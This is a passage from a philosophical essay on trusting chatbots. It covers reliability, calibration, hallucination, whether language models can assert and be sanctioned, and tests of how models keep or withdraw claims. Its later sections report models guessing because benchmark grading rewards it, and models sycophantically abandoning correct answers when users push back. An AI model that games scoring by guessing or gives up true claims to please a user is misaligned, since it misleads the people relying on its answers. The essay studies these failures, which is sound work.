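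Durán and Karin Jongsma applied the view to medical AI in 2021, and Durán extended it to machine learning generally in *Beyond Transparency* (2025). There, an algorithm is reliable if people have specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators, which include performance metrics, expert competence and the research culture. This definition seems to confuse reliability with good practice, which is only evidence of it. Goldman's theory requires the algorithm to be reliable in fact, and a careful laboratory can still produce an algorithm that is usually wrong, while a careless one can produce a reliable algorithm by luck.

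Symons and Alvarado (2019), in *Epistemic Entitlements and the Practice of Computer Simulation*, argue that trust in simulations should rest on empirical evidence, good engineering practice and established theoretical principles. They warn that without these, simulation risks becoming little more than speculation. Language models do worst on the third requirement. Engineers base bridge simulations on mechanics, but no comparable theory predicts which questions a given chatbot will answer correctly.

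The driver probably has none of this evidence. A strict reliabilist will say she doesn't need it as long as the system is reliable. But then she resembles Norman, whose clairvoyance worked although he had no reason to think so. She is better placed than he was if she knows that other people have tested the system and if she would probably have heard about bad results. Brandom would add that somebody has to be able to cite the system's reliability as a reason, and the testers can do that for her.

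### Tacit knowledge as a common cause

All these tests assess a model's output. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) instead considers what produces that output, and proposes that a language model can have tacit knowledge. She takes the idea from Martin Davies, who distinguished three cases in 1990. A system knows a rule explicitly if it looks the rule up, as a program with a database of capital cities does. It merely conforms to a rule if its outputs match the rule, however it arrives at them. It knows a rule tacitly if the rule isn't written down anywhere in it, but a single internal cause accounts for all the outputs that the rule covers.

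Suppose a small network completes both "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, you have to travel to" with "Paris". It may have memorised the two sentences separately, or one component may produce both answers. Nobody could tell which from the answers alone. But changing a shared component would change every answer about the tower, whereas changing one memorised sentence would affect only that sentence.

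Davies set three conditions for tacit knowledge. The inputs and outputs must have meanings, a common cause must process all inputs that concern the same fact, and those inputs must share a feature that engages this cause. He thought neural networks failed the third condition, because a network represents "coffee" differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding relaxes this condition, requiring only that inputs with similar meanings have similar representations. Language models meet this requirement by turning words into lists of numbers that are close together when the words are related.

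Her main evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They disrupted a model's internal activity until it stopped giving the right answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which parts brought the answer back. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then altered weights there, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such changes mostly carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated answers unchanged, as expected if they had found a common cause.

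Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits didn't carry over to paraphrases, and some affected unrelated answers. When Peter Hase and colleagues repeated the work in 2023, edits elsewhere in the model worked about as well, so the tracing method may not find where a model stores a fact. The model she discusses, GPT-J, is also an early one. To confirm her proposal, researchers would need to show in newer models that changing one mechanism changes the answers that depend on a fact and no others. They would also need a tracing method that reliably finds this mechanism, which may be spread over several layers.

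Even then, tacit knowledge in this sense doesn't have to be true. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome could meet Davies's conditions as well as one that places it in Paris. Budding sets aside whether such a state deserves to be called knowledge in any stronger sense. Her proposal is useful to the driver because it gives a causal reason for counting certain questions together. If one mechanism produces the answers to several versions of a question, a correct answer to one version is evidence about the others. But asking again in different words is then a poor check, because a mistake in the shared mechanism will show up every time.

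### Calibration

A reliable system can still be wrong, so it helps if its replies come with a trustworthy measure of confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain calibration with Philip Dawid's 1982 definition for weather forecasters. A forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability of rain she announces, it rains on that fraction of the days for which she announces it.

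The table uses invented figures for two systems that each answer 1,000 questions and state their confidence in every answer.

| Stated confidence | Answers | True answers, system A | True answers, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 120 (60%) | 90 (45%) |
| 80% | 300 | 240 (80%) | 180 (60%) |
| 95% | 500 | 475 (95%) | 400 (80%) |

System A is calibrated and system B is overconfident. Someone who had this table could still use system B by reading "80%" as 60%, much as the driver could use the sign with the crossed wires. A calibrated forecaster can also be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

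Developers can check how well a language model's internal probabilities match the facts. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After pre-training, the probabilities the model gave to answers A, B, C and D matched well with how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, the match was noticeably worse. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities.

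This internal kind of calibration doesn't prevent false statements, as Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Suppose a model's training text gives no clue to a woman's birthday. The model might reasonably give each of the 365 dates the same probability, but if software then picks one to print, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. The number of facts that appear only once in the training text helps to show how many others are missing from it. If 20% of the birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

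Their 2025 paper generalises the argument by using the model as a classifier. The classifier accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They test it on a mixture of half valid statements and half errors, and prove that

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification − two correction terms.

The first correction is small when there are many more possible errors than valid statements, and the second is small when the model is well calibrated. If there is no pattern to learn in the birthdays, the classifier can do little better than reject every date. It then misclassifies all the valid statements, which are half of the mixture. Its error rate is therefore one half, and twice that is one, so nearly every birthday the model generates will be false.

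This result applies only to models that have had no training beyond pre-training. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and print "I don't know" to all others. It would make no such errors, though it wouldn't be calibrated in this technical sense. Kalai and colleagues therefore also have to explain why later training doesn't teach models to decline to answer more often.

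### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Their explanation is that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One is SWE-bench, which counts a software repair as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to award marks from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still get a lower mark than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

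Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. The first declines the other 30, and the second guesses and gets six of them right. The second model scores 76 and the first scores 70, although the second has made 24 false statements and the first has made none. A developer who picks models by their scores will keep the second one. The example shows that this grading rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from it. To measure that, developers would have to train similar models under different grading rules.

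Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the probability that an answer is right is *p*, the expected score for giving it is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only above the threshold. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, apparently by mistake, since a penalty of 2 would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two-thirds.) The two cases come out as follows:

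| Confidence | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | "I don't know" |

Under this rule the model that declined 30 questions still scores 70. The model that guessed scores 76 − 24 × 3 = 4.

### The threshold as a rule for asserting

Kalai and colleagues designed this rule for examinations, but it can also serve as a norm of assertion, under which one should state something only if one's confidence in it is above *t*. It is more permissive than Williamson's knowledge rule. When Lucy tells Miriam that Miriam won't win the office lottery, Lucy's chance of being right is 1,999 in 2,000, so she passes a threshold of 0.99 even if she doesn't know it. Liam's 55% prediction about dinner passes at 0.5 but not at 0.75. The quiz contestant who guessed a date was playing under ordinary right-or-wrong grading,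 where *t* = 0. Because *t* can vary, the rule suits Mandelkern and Dorst's view that the acceptable risk of error depends on the occasion.

The penalty for a false answer determines the threshold. If a false answer does nine times as much harm as a true one does good, the threshold should be 0.9. A tourist and an ambulance driver who ask about the same bridge would want different thresholds, and a chatbot usually can't tell which of them is asking. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harms, but they think this is impractical for a benchmark because the harms depend on who is using the system and for what. They prefer to state a somewhat arbitrary threshold openly, so everyone knows what the test rewards. A tester could also ask the same questions at several thresholds and see whether the system stops giving its weaker answers as the penalty rises.

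A confidence threshold protects readers only if the confidence is calibrated. At *t* = 0.75, the rule permits system B in the first table to give all the answers for which it states 80% confidence. Only 60% of these are true, so the system loses an average of 0.6 points per answer. If the rule instead required an answer's real chance of being right to exceed the threshold, a system could still apply it only by estimating that chance. Glüer and Wikforss made a similar point about the norm of believing only what is true. The remedy is similar too, since developers can work on the estimates separately by training and testing for calibration.

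### From a benchmark score to a single answer

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that leading models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks in graduate-level science, advanced mathematics, programming and professional examinations. They also warn that such scores can mislead. The training text may have included a benchmark's questions, or others much like them, or a model may be relying on superficial patterns that correlate with the right answers. In either case, it may succeed on the benchmark but fail when someone changes the wording slightly. Failures can mislead as well, since a model may have the ability being tested but fail because of some unrelated feature of the test.

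Even an honestly reported score is an average over a particular set of questions, so, like the driver's record with barns, it depends on which cases one counts. A test made up of famous birthdays, for example, would miss a model's errors on obscure ones. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, since it appears in so many texts. But on 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

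The same model couldn't count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". It printed 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in tests on 9 May 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that works through problems step by step, counted letters reliably. These results show that a company's name, or a high score on a harder test, is a poor guide to whether a model will answer an easy question correctly. The developers have since released newer models, which may not make the same mistakes.

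Calibration doesn't remove the problem. System A gave 300 answers with 80% confidence, and 240 of them were true. Suppose 200 of these answers were about motorways and 190 were true, while the other 100 were about small local bridges and only 50 were true. The system is calibrated over all 300 answers, but a driver who asks about a local bridge and reads "80% confident" should expect only a 50% chance that the answer is true. If she narrows the class further, to this bridge on this morning, there may be no earlier answers to count.

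She can still collect evidence about this particular answer. If she asks several times and gets different replies, as with the three birthdays, the system is probably guessing. Getting the same reply every time is weaker evidence that it is true, because a model can consistently repeat a common misconception. She would learn more by finding out whether the software fetched a traffic notice this morning.

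## Whether a machine can make a claim and answer for it, 2006 to 2026

A driver can rely on a chatbot as she relies on a thermometer, without deciding whether it claims anything. But if Ana tells her the bridge is closed and it turns out to be open, the driver can also ask Ana to explain herself, and blame her if she made it up. Whether it makes sense to treat a chatbot this way depends on whether it can make a claim and answer for it. Brandom gave a detailed account of what claiming involves and applied it to computers well before today's chatbots existed.

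### Brandom on programs and training

Brandom gave the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 2006 and published them in 2008 as *Between Saying and Doing*. In the third lecture he considers whether a program could give a computer the ability to speak a language. Long division shows what this would involve. Someone who can multiply and subtract can divide large numbers by doing these things in the right order, so an algorithm, or fixed procedure, builds the new ability out of the old ones. Brandom takes classical artificial intelligence to claim that an algorithm could likewise build speech out of abilities that something without a language could have. He argues against this roughly as follows:

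1. What a new belief bears on depends on what else a speaker believes, so she might have to revise any of her beliefs when she learns something.
2. Language also lets her describe endless changes that don't matter. Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so by switching it on he turns every particle in the universe into a fridgeon.
3. A speaker therefore has to ignore nearly all the changes she could describe, and still notice the few that matter.
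4. Creatures without language never face this task, because they can't respond to properties like being a fridgeon at all. It is therefore hard to see how an algorithm could build the skill out of their abilities.

This makes the classical claim doubtful but doesn't refute it, since an algorithm can produce an ability that none of its steps resembles. Brandom thought people acquire the skill through training, in which a teacher builds on whatever the learner already does, without needing a recipe that works for every learner.

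Language models don't fit neatly on either side of this contrast. Developers train them, but they run as a very long series of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. If such a model could really speak, the claim Brandom doubted would be true, even though no programmer could have written the algorithm.

Brandom returned to the subject in a July 2018 interview, which Frápolli and Wischin (2019) published in *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle*. He saw nothing in principle to stop a computer from reasoning and making claims, and he rejected John Searle's argument that nothing can think without being conscious. He thought it would be easier for a computer to join human conversation, using words that people have already made meaningful, than for a group of computers to give meaning to their own messages without help from people. He said that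 computers were already "second-class members of our discursive community", because people use them to extend their senses and treat them as reporters.

Brandom thought the main obstacle was that everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, meaning that a new premise can spoil a good inference, as Carla's news about the stuck sign did. He doubted that neural networks were suited to this problem, though he thought it was too early to say. ChatGPT appeared more than four years later. A current chatbot told that the sign has been stuck since Friday will probably stop treating it as evidence, so this obstacle looks much smaller than it did, although chatbots still fail in experiments.

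Brandom had a further requirement, which he also applied to apes. Creatures have to distinguish being committed to a claim from being entitled to it, and attribute both to one another. Treating some behaviour as appropriate and some as inappropriate isn't enough. He drew a sharp line between those who do this and those who don't. Most of the later arguments about chatbots concern whether they meet this requirement.

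### Matching patterns and following norms

*LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that chatbots do not assert anything. Sambrotta (2026) reports and defends its argument in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. To assert something, a speaker has to follow norms of inference and undertake commitments. Training gives a language model only statistical regularities about which tokens tend to follow which, and fitting a regularity is not following a norm, as Brandom argued against regularism. So a chatbot that prints a good inference does what the norm requires without following it.

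The argument moves too quickly from how a model works to what it can't do. Brandom objected to defining correctness as fitting a pattern. His objection doesn't show that something can't obey norms if its behaviour has a statistical explanation. A neuroscientist who fully described the witness's brain would also mention only causes and regularities, but nobody would conclude that the witness makes no claims.

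Sambrotta therefore needs another difference between people and models, and finds it in how they learn. Adults who correct a child treat her as having made a commitment. They challenge her, and expect her to defend what she said or take it back. Sambrotta thinks fine-tuning does nothing comparable, even when it uses people's judgements.

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, see the same training as a source of norms for the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same question, and developers use their choices to train a second model that gives each reply a score. For each pair, the training tries to reduce

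loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred reply − score of the other reply), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

The loss is about 0.13 if the preferred reply scores 2 points higher than the other and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower, so the scoring model learns to rank replies as people do. Developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

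The people who compare the replies are applying norms. One may reject a reply because it is false, another because it is unsupported, and a third because it is rude, but the formula records each choice only as a preference for one reply over another. The score doesn't distinguish a claim that a speaker has no right to make from one that is badly put. By itself, this training supplies the contrast between appropriate and inappropriate that Brandom found insufficient in apes. A model could still learn the richer distinction from its pre-training text, which is full of people challenging one another, giving reasons and backing down.

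Arai and Tsugawa's main argument is about meaning. Because inferentialism doesn't start from what is in a speaker's mind, it can apply to a language model without settling whether the model has intentions or consciousness. This is an advantage over theories that start from intentions, but it shows at most that a chatbot's sentences have meaning. The sentence on a road sign has meaning too, but the sign doesn't make a claim. Arai and Tsugawa also propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on human feedback, which is harder to accept. If the people rating replies all preferred "The bridge is closed" while the bridge was open, the sentence would still be false.

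Another argument in favour of chatbots starts from Brandom's view that reasoning doesn't require consciousness. He distinguishes *sapience*, the ability to use concepts, from *sentience*, the awareness that animals have. Sambrotta cites Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026) as a recent proposal that the first can exist without the second. An inferentialist can argue for this on the grounds that having a concept means mastering the inferences that involve it, and that something could master these from text alone. Words like "red" pose a difficulty, because speakers also have to apply them to things they see. But a person blind from birth can know that red things are coloured and that ripe tomatoes are red, and she can make claims about red things on other people's word.

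Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, argues that any AI system able to join in the game of exchanging reasons belongs in that space, and that the complexity of its neural network is no obstacle. He seems right about complexity, since nobody checks a person's neurons before arguing with her. Whether he is right about the game depends on what playing involves. A child who has learned how chess pieces move can copy a grandmaster's game from a book, and every move will be legal, but she isn't playing against him. A chatbot does much better because it can respond to moves it has never seen, though Marchettoni's opponents would say it still has nothing at stake.

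### Repairing a conversation

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, explains more clearly what may be missing. His example is an image-captioning system that has learned to print "There is a tiger" when shown a picture of one. If it is usually right, it conforms to a norm. A person who says the same thing also participates in the norm: she can offer the norm as a reason, ask others for their reasons, and argue about whether the norm applies. If a friend tells her that the animal is a leopard, she can reply that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots.

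Such exchanges are common. Schlangen cites research in which adults tried to clarify about half of very young children's attempts to communicate, and a study of several languages in which people tried to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. People also argue about the norms themselves. In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes, although botanists call them fruit. Schlangen uses cases like this to answer the objection that a sufficiently accurate system would never need correcting. Accuracy requires a settled standard, and there may not be one for a word like "weed".

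As a description of behaviour, this distinction no longer separates people from machines very well. Schlangen was writing about systems such as GPT-3, which in May 2022 printed the same sentence about the colour green whether he asked it to describe green or to pick out a green object. Today's chatbots can ask what a user means, explain why they used a word and accept a correction. But Schlangen's second argument doesn't depend on how well a system talks. He holds that organisations have to take responsibility for a system's "commitments" because the system can't "suffer the consequences" when those commitments turn out to be unwarranted.

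### Respect for the listener

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that chatbots lack an attitude towards the people they address. Part of the argument is that of a speaker who wants to inform somebody. She takes into account what the other person is trying to find out, and tries to say something true, relevant and clear. Almotahari calls the disposition to do this *discursive respect*, and argues:

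1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models can't have it.
3. So they can't be cooperative speakers.
4. To make assertions, something must be able to pass on knowledge as people do when an assertion fully succeeds.
5. Passing on knowledge in that way requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't make assertions.

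Almotahari offers this argument because he thinks simpler ones fail. One simpler argument is that chatbots can't assert because they have no beliefs or intentions. A defender can answer that chatbots make "quasi-assertions", which inform people just as well. Passengers learn about a gate change from an airport computer's announcement in much the same way as they would from an employee. Almotahari replies that if quasi-assertion requires cooperation, chatbots can't do it either, and that if it doesn't, it isn't how people normally pass on knowledge.

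The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which Almotahari defends in an unusual way. When people work on something together and one of them respects the other's part in it, the other owes respect in return. Someone who accepts the benefit and gives nothing back is free riding, or "mooching", as Almotahari puts it. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its users, they would owe it the same. He maintains that they don't owe it this respect, and concludes that it has none for them.

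But people might owe a chatbot nothing for a different reason. If Ben takes Ana's help and deliberately misleads her in return, he wrongs her partly because he is ignoring her aims. A chatbot could be disposed to give due weight to the driver's question, and to answer accordingly, without having any interests that the driver could damage. Almotahari's definition covers only how someone deliberates and acts, so a defender could accept it and say that people owe something in return for respect only when the one who shows it has interests that can be damaged.

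Premise 5 also implies, oddly, that a swindler who is incapable of caring what anyone else wants to know can't assert anything. Yet if she tells Ben that the bridge is closed, he can still hold her to it, and it would be strange for her to defend herself by saying she had never asserted anything. Almotahari says that he uses "assertion" for speech that transmits knowledge within a shared inquiry, and that others may use the word more broadly. His argument may well show that talking to a chatbot isn't a cooperative relationship between two people, but it is a weaker reason for a commitment theorist, who defines assertion by what a speaker answers for, to deny that chatbots assert.

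### Is treating a chatbot as committed enough?

On Brandom's account, the drinker who took the recruiter's shilling was committed to serve because the army was entitled to treat him as committed. This suggests a quick argument that chatbots can be committed too. Many users already treat a chatbot's replies as claims, ask it for reasons, and complain when it contradicts itself. If people create commitments by attributing them, perhaps these users have made the chatbot committed to what it says.

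Treating something as committed can't be enough to make it committed. Suppose the tavern's dog picks up the shilling and the officers write its name on the roll. The dog has no duty to serve, because it can't find out what it has taken on or decide to do it. Similarly, a man who argued with the parrot at the bridge wouldn't turn its squawks into claims. If he could, Brandom would have no grounds for saying that the parrot lacks concepts and the human reporter has them.

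So an attribution can be wrong, however many people make it. For it to be correct, the chatbot apparently has to keep score itself, and it isn't obvious what that takes. Given the conversation between Ana and Carla, a chatbot could probably produce a table of who is committed and entitled to what. But O'Shea's anthropologist could do that too, without taking part in the conversation or letting the score affect her own claims. A participant relies on a claim only while she regards the speaker as entitled to it, and she gives up or defends her own claims when somebody challenges them. A chatbot would count as keeping score in this sense if its record of the conversation controlled what it went on to print, including what it printed about its own earlier replies. Researchers have been testing for this since 2023.

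In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) denies that such tests could show that a machine has any standing. On his view, everything normative in the exchange comes from people. They decide whether a reply is correct and bear the responsibility, and the reply counts for something only because they take it up. To have a commitment is to occupy a position among others who can challenge it, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements. Fenoglio argues that no behavioural evidence can establish that a system occupies such a position, however capable it becomes.

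This is only partly right, as a comparison with driving licences shows. A perfect test result is not a licence, because a licence is a standing that an authority grants. But the authority grants it because of how well people can drive, and it would owe a reason to anyone it refused who had passed every test. Similarly, people treat children as answerable for their claims once the children can explain and defend them. So if a chatbot's behaviour met the same standard, Fenoglio would need to say why it should still be refused the same standing. His best reason is that nobody can impose a sanction on it, though he leaves open whether future institutions might change that.

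### What would count as a sanction

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, build their theory around this point. They hold that an asserter must meet two conditions:

- **Function.** It must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are.
- **Sanction.** The agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it.

Butlin and Viebahn derive the second condition from the idea that assertion is a social practice with norms. A model fresh from pre-training fails the first condition. Developers may get it to meet that condition by fine-tuning it for correctness, or for "groundedness", which roughly means that its replies agree with a source. But Butlin and Viebahn think the fine-tuned model still fails the second condition, and so can't assert anything.

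Millikan's idea that a habit's function depends on why it survived helps explain the first condition. Pre-training strengthens whatever makes a model better at predicting text, and false sentences are often easy to predict. Fine-tuning for correctness, by contrast, strengthens a way of replying because the replies were true. But the sensor and road sign at the bridge also have the function of describing, and they assert nothing, so it must mainly be the sanction condition that distinguishes assertions from other descriptions.

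The requirement that an asserter be open to sanction needs careful stating. Suppose a man tells a nurse where he hid his will and then dies. Nobody can sanction him any more, but he still made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he had been open to sanction all his life, and that this is how he became able to make assertions. But a developer also corrects a model thousands of times before releasing it. If earlier sanctions are enough for the dying man, someone who thinks chatbots can make assertions will ask why earlier training isn't enough for the model.

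The table sets out what can happen after a chatbot gives a false reply.

| Response | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use ratings of the reply in training | The model's weights | Until they retrain or replace the model |
| The user objects during the conversation | The text that the model continues | Until the conversation ends or the software drops that text |
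| Software saves a note of the objection | The text it adds to later conversations | Until someone deletes the note |
| The user stops believing the chatbot | Nothing in the chatbot | As long as the user remembers |

Training changes a model the most, but it is the least like a sanction. Parents correct a child's words long before she can make claims, so correction can help a child become a speaker without penalising anything she has asserted. The driver who was misled also usually has no part in the training. If she reports the mistake, a developer may use her report months later to train a new model, and it is unclear whether that corrects the chatbot that misled her or replaces it.

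An objection made during the conversation comes from the right person and concerns a particular claim. The driver can write that she is standing on the bridge and that cars are crossing it. Her message becomes part of the text the model continues, so the chatbot may withdraw its claim and apologise. The effect normally ends with the conversation, but that doesn't make the objection worthless as a sanction. A man with severe amnesia can be embarrassed to hear that his claim is false and forget everything within ten minutes, yet few people would say that he can't assert anything.

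Memory across conversations removes even this limit. Suppose the software saves a note that the chatbot was wrong about the bridge on Monday because it had relied on an old notice. On Tuesday the software adds the note to the driver's new question, and the chatbot checks the county's traffic page before replying. The driver's objection to a specific claim has made the same system she dealt with more careful towards her.

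Whether this is a sanction depends on whether a sanction has to be bad for its recipient. If it only has to make a repeated offence less likely, the note is enough. But then a technician who adjusts the sensor on the barrier has sanctioned the sensor. One might reply that the note, unlike the adjustment, works by stating what was wrong and why. A chatbot responds to what a correction means, which a sensor cannot do and which is part of what people do when they accept criticism.

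If a sanction does have to be bad for whoever receives it, the chatbot needs something to lose. It doesn't obviously need feelings. A court can fine a company, which has no feelings, although the people who own and run it do. The offender in Brandom's story of the hut and the leaf loses only his permission to attend a festival. Similarly, a developer could let an AI agent that carries out tasks over weeks use certain tools only while its reports remain accurate. Losing the tools would hinder whatever it was pursuing. Those who think a goal is just a state that guides behaviour will call this a real loss. Almotahari probably would not, since he describes his own premise as a version of John Haugeland's remark that the trouble with AI is that "computers don't give a damn".

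The last row of the table doesn't count as a sanction under any of these views. A user who stops believing the chatbot has removed its entitlement on her own scorecard, but she can do the same to a road sign. Losing credibility matters to Ana because she knows about it and wants people to listen to her.

### Verdicts between yes and no

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find the arguments on both sides weighty and propose that chatbots make *proto-assertions*. They base this category on how assertion develops in children. There must be something between Brandom's twenty-month-old, who says that the house is on fire without claiming it, and his seven-year-old sister, who can claim it.

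Sambrotta objects that a young child has an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, whereas a chatbot responds to a different, statistical kind of norm. This repeats the disputed claim about regularities. A better objection is that the child and the chatbot are incomplete in opposite ways. A three-year-old can't say much to defend her claims, but she minds when nobody believes her and remembers being caught in a fib. A chatbot can produce a page of reasons but may have nothing to lose. They aren't both halfway along a single path from babbling to full assertion, so using the same name for what they do hides what each of them lacks.

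Fictionalists such as Fintan Mallory suggest that people who talk to chatbots are engaged in make-believe, and treat the replies as if someone had asserted them. Williams and Bayne reject this, while Sambrotta finds it helpful and proposes to call the replies "degenerate speech acts". In Sambrotta's view, a chatbot's reply has the form of an assertion, but nobody undertakes the commitment that an assertion involves. Similarly, when an actor performs a wedding, the words are right but nobody is married afterwards, because the actor had no authority to marry anyone. The comparison is apt, though it assumes that the chatbot can't undertake a commitment. The make-believe theory can explain why the driver really turns her car round, since people can learn real facts by pretending, as when they use a toy car to show how an accident happened. But most users don't seem to be pretending.

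Perhaps the disagreement arises because people define "assertion" differently. In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili argues that machines' utterances satisfy different accounts of assertion to different degrees. A reply that puts forward a sentence as true meets a minimal definition, but a definition that requires the speaker to accept responsibility is much harder to meet.

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, gives a similar answer about content. He starts from Huw Price's distinction between representing something by tracking it, as a fuel gauge tracks the level in the tank, and representing it by having a place in a pattern of inferences. Leighton thinks language models clearly do the second. A model's sentence "The capital of France is Paris" is also about Paris in the way a person's would be, if one's theory requires only that people take it that way. It may not be if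 the theory requires the speaker to have intentions or the right causal links to the city.

But Leighton doesn't extend this tolerance to responsibility. He distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the ability to track norms and adapt to them, from *norm-responsibility*, the ability to own a commitment and be accountable for it. He says language models have a good deal of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility. So two people with different theories of content could leave open whether the chatbot said anything, but they would still have to settle who should answer to the driver. Leighton warns that if people mistake sensitivity for responsibility, developers and the organisations that use their systems may escape blame for the harm those systems cause.

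### Speaking through a machine

One way to find someone who answers for a chatbot's words is to treat the words as another party's assertion. A press secretary who announces a minister's decision commits the minister, even if the minister never saw the wording. The minister has made a *proxy assertion*, which is an assertion one party makes through words that another person or a machine produces. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems in this way. If Ana has a chatbot write to Ben that the bridge is closed, and sends the message under her name, she has told him so and can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't choose the words.

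The case is less clear when nobody reads the sentence before the driver does. If the county puts a chatbot on its traffic page, the county seems to be telling her that the bridge is closed, much as it would through an employee at a help desk. The county never approved that particular sentence, but it doesn't approve each of the employee's sentences either. It has authorised both to answer questions about roads. It probably hasn't authorised either to give medical advice, so if the chatbot recommends a drug, it is doubtful that the county has recommended it. (Courts have had to decide similar questions about companies since 2024.)

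Sambrotta argues that when the driver uses a general-purpose chatbot, there is usually no identifiable party on whose behalf it makes a claim. The developer has no opinion about the bridge and may warn users that replies can be wrong. It would be strange to say that the developer asserted everything the chatbot printed that day, especially if it told one user that the bridge was open and another that it was closed. The developer can still be responsible for releasing an unreliable product, just as a manufacturer can be responsible for a faulty thermometer without having claimed that the room was warm.

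In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) start from the possibility that nobody has asserted what a machine prints. They argue that a machine's "assertions" can therefore justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never made.

If the driver believes the bridge is closed because she thinks she has someone's word for it, Sparrow and Flenady are right that there must be someone who gave it. But she may have a different reason. If she knows that the chatbot has been right about local bridges 98 times out of 100, its reply is good evidence, as the thermometer's reading is, even if the developer disclaims all responsibility. Sparrow and Flenady could say that whoever compiled that record must vouch for it, which seems true if the driver has only read about the record, but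 isn't true if she kept it herself.

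## Tests of whether models support, keep and withdraw their claims, 2023 to 2026

A researcher can study how a chatbot responds to a challenge without first deciding whether anyone can sanction the chatbot. When Carla challenged Ana's claim, Ana supported it by citing the road sign, and she should have withdrawn the claim once she heard that the sign was stuck. Researchers have tested whether language models support and withdraw their claims in similar ways. Many of the tests concern sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth.

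### Keeping a claim when someone denies it

Lee and Chowdhary (2025), in *AssertBench*, took 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset and showed each one to seven models in three versions. The user said she knew the statement was correct in the first, that she knew it was incorrect in the second, and that she didn't know in the third. She never gave a reason. A model passed if it gave the same verdict on the statement in the first two versions. OpenAI's o3-mini did badly, with its accuracy rising by over 35% when the user vouched for a statement and falling by nearly 30% when she denied it. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was more accurate in both cases than when the user had no opinion.

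Six of the seven models were more consistent about statements they had misjudged in the neutral version than about those they had judged correctly. Lee and Chowdhary compare this to people who are overconfident because they know little. But they count a model as knowing a fact if it gives one correct verdict, which could be a lucky guess. Consistency also has limited value, since a model that called all 2,000 statements false would be perfectly consistent. Lee and Chowdhary also found that o3-mini had stated, on average, 89% confidence in the verdicts it later kept and 71% in those it later changed. This is more encouraging, because it makes sense to give up less certain claims first.

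In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro mathematical and medical questions, then rebutted their answers. The models changed between right and wrong answers in 58.19% of cases. They went from right to wrong in 14.66% of cases and from wrong to right in 43.5%.

The 14.66% figure understates how often the models abandoned right answers, because it is a share of all cases, including those where the first answer was wrong. If 43.5% of cases began with a wrong answer that the model then corrected, at most 56.5% began with a right one. So the models abandoned at least a quarter of their right first answers (14.66 ÷ 56.5 = 26%).

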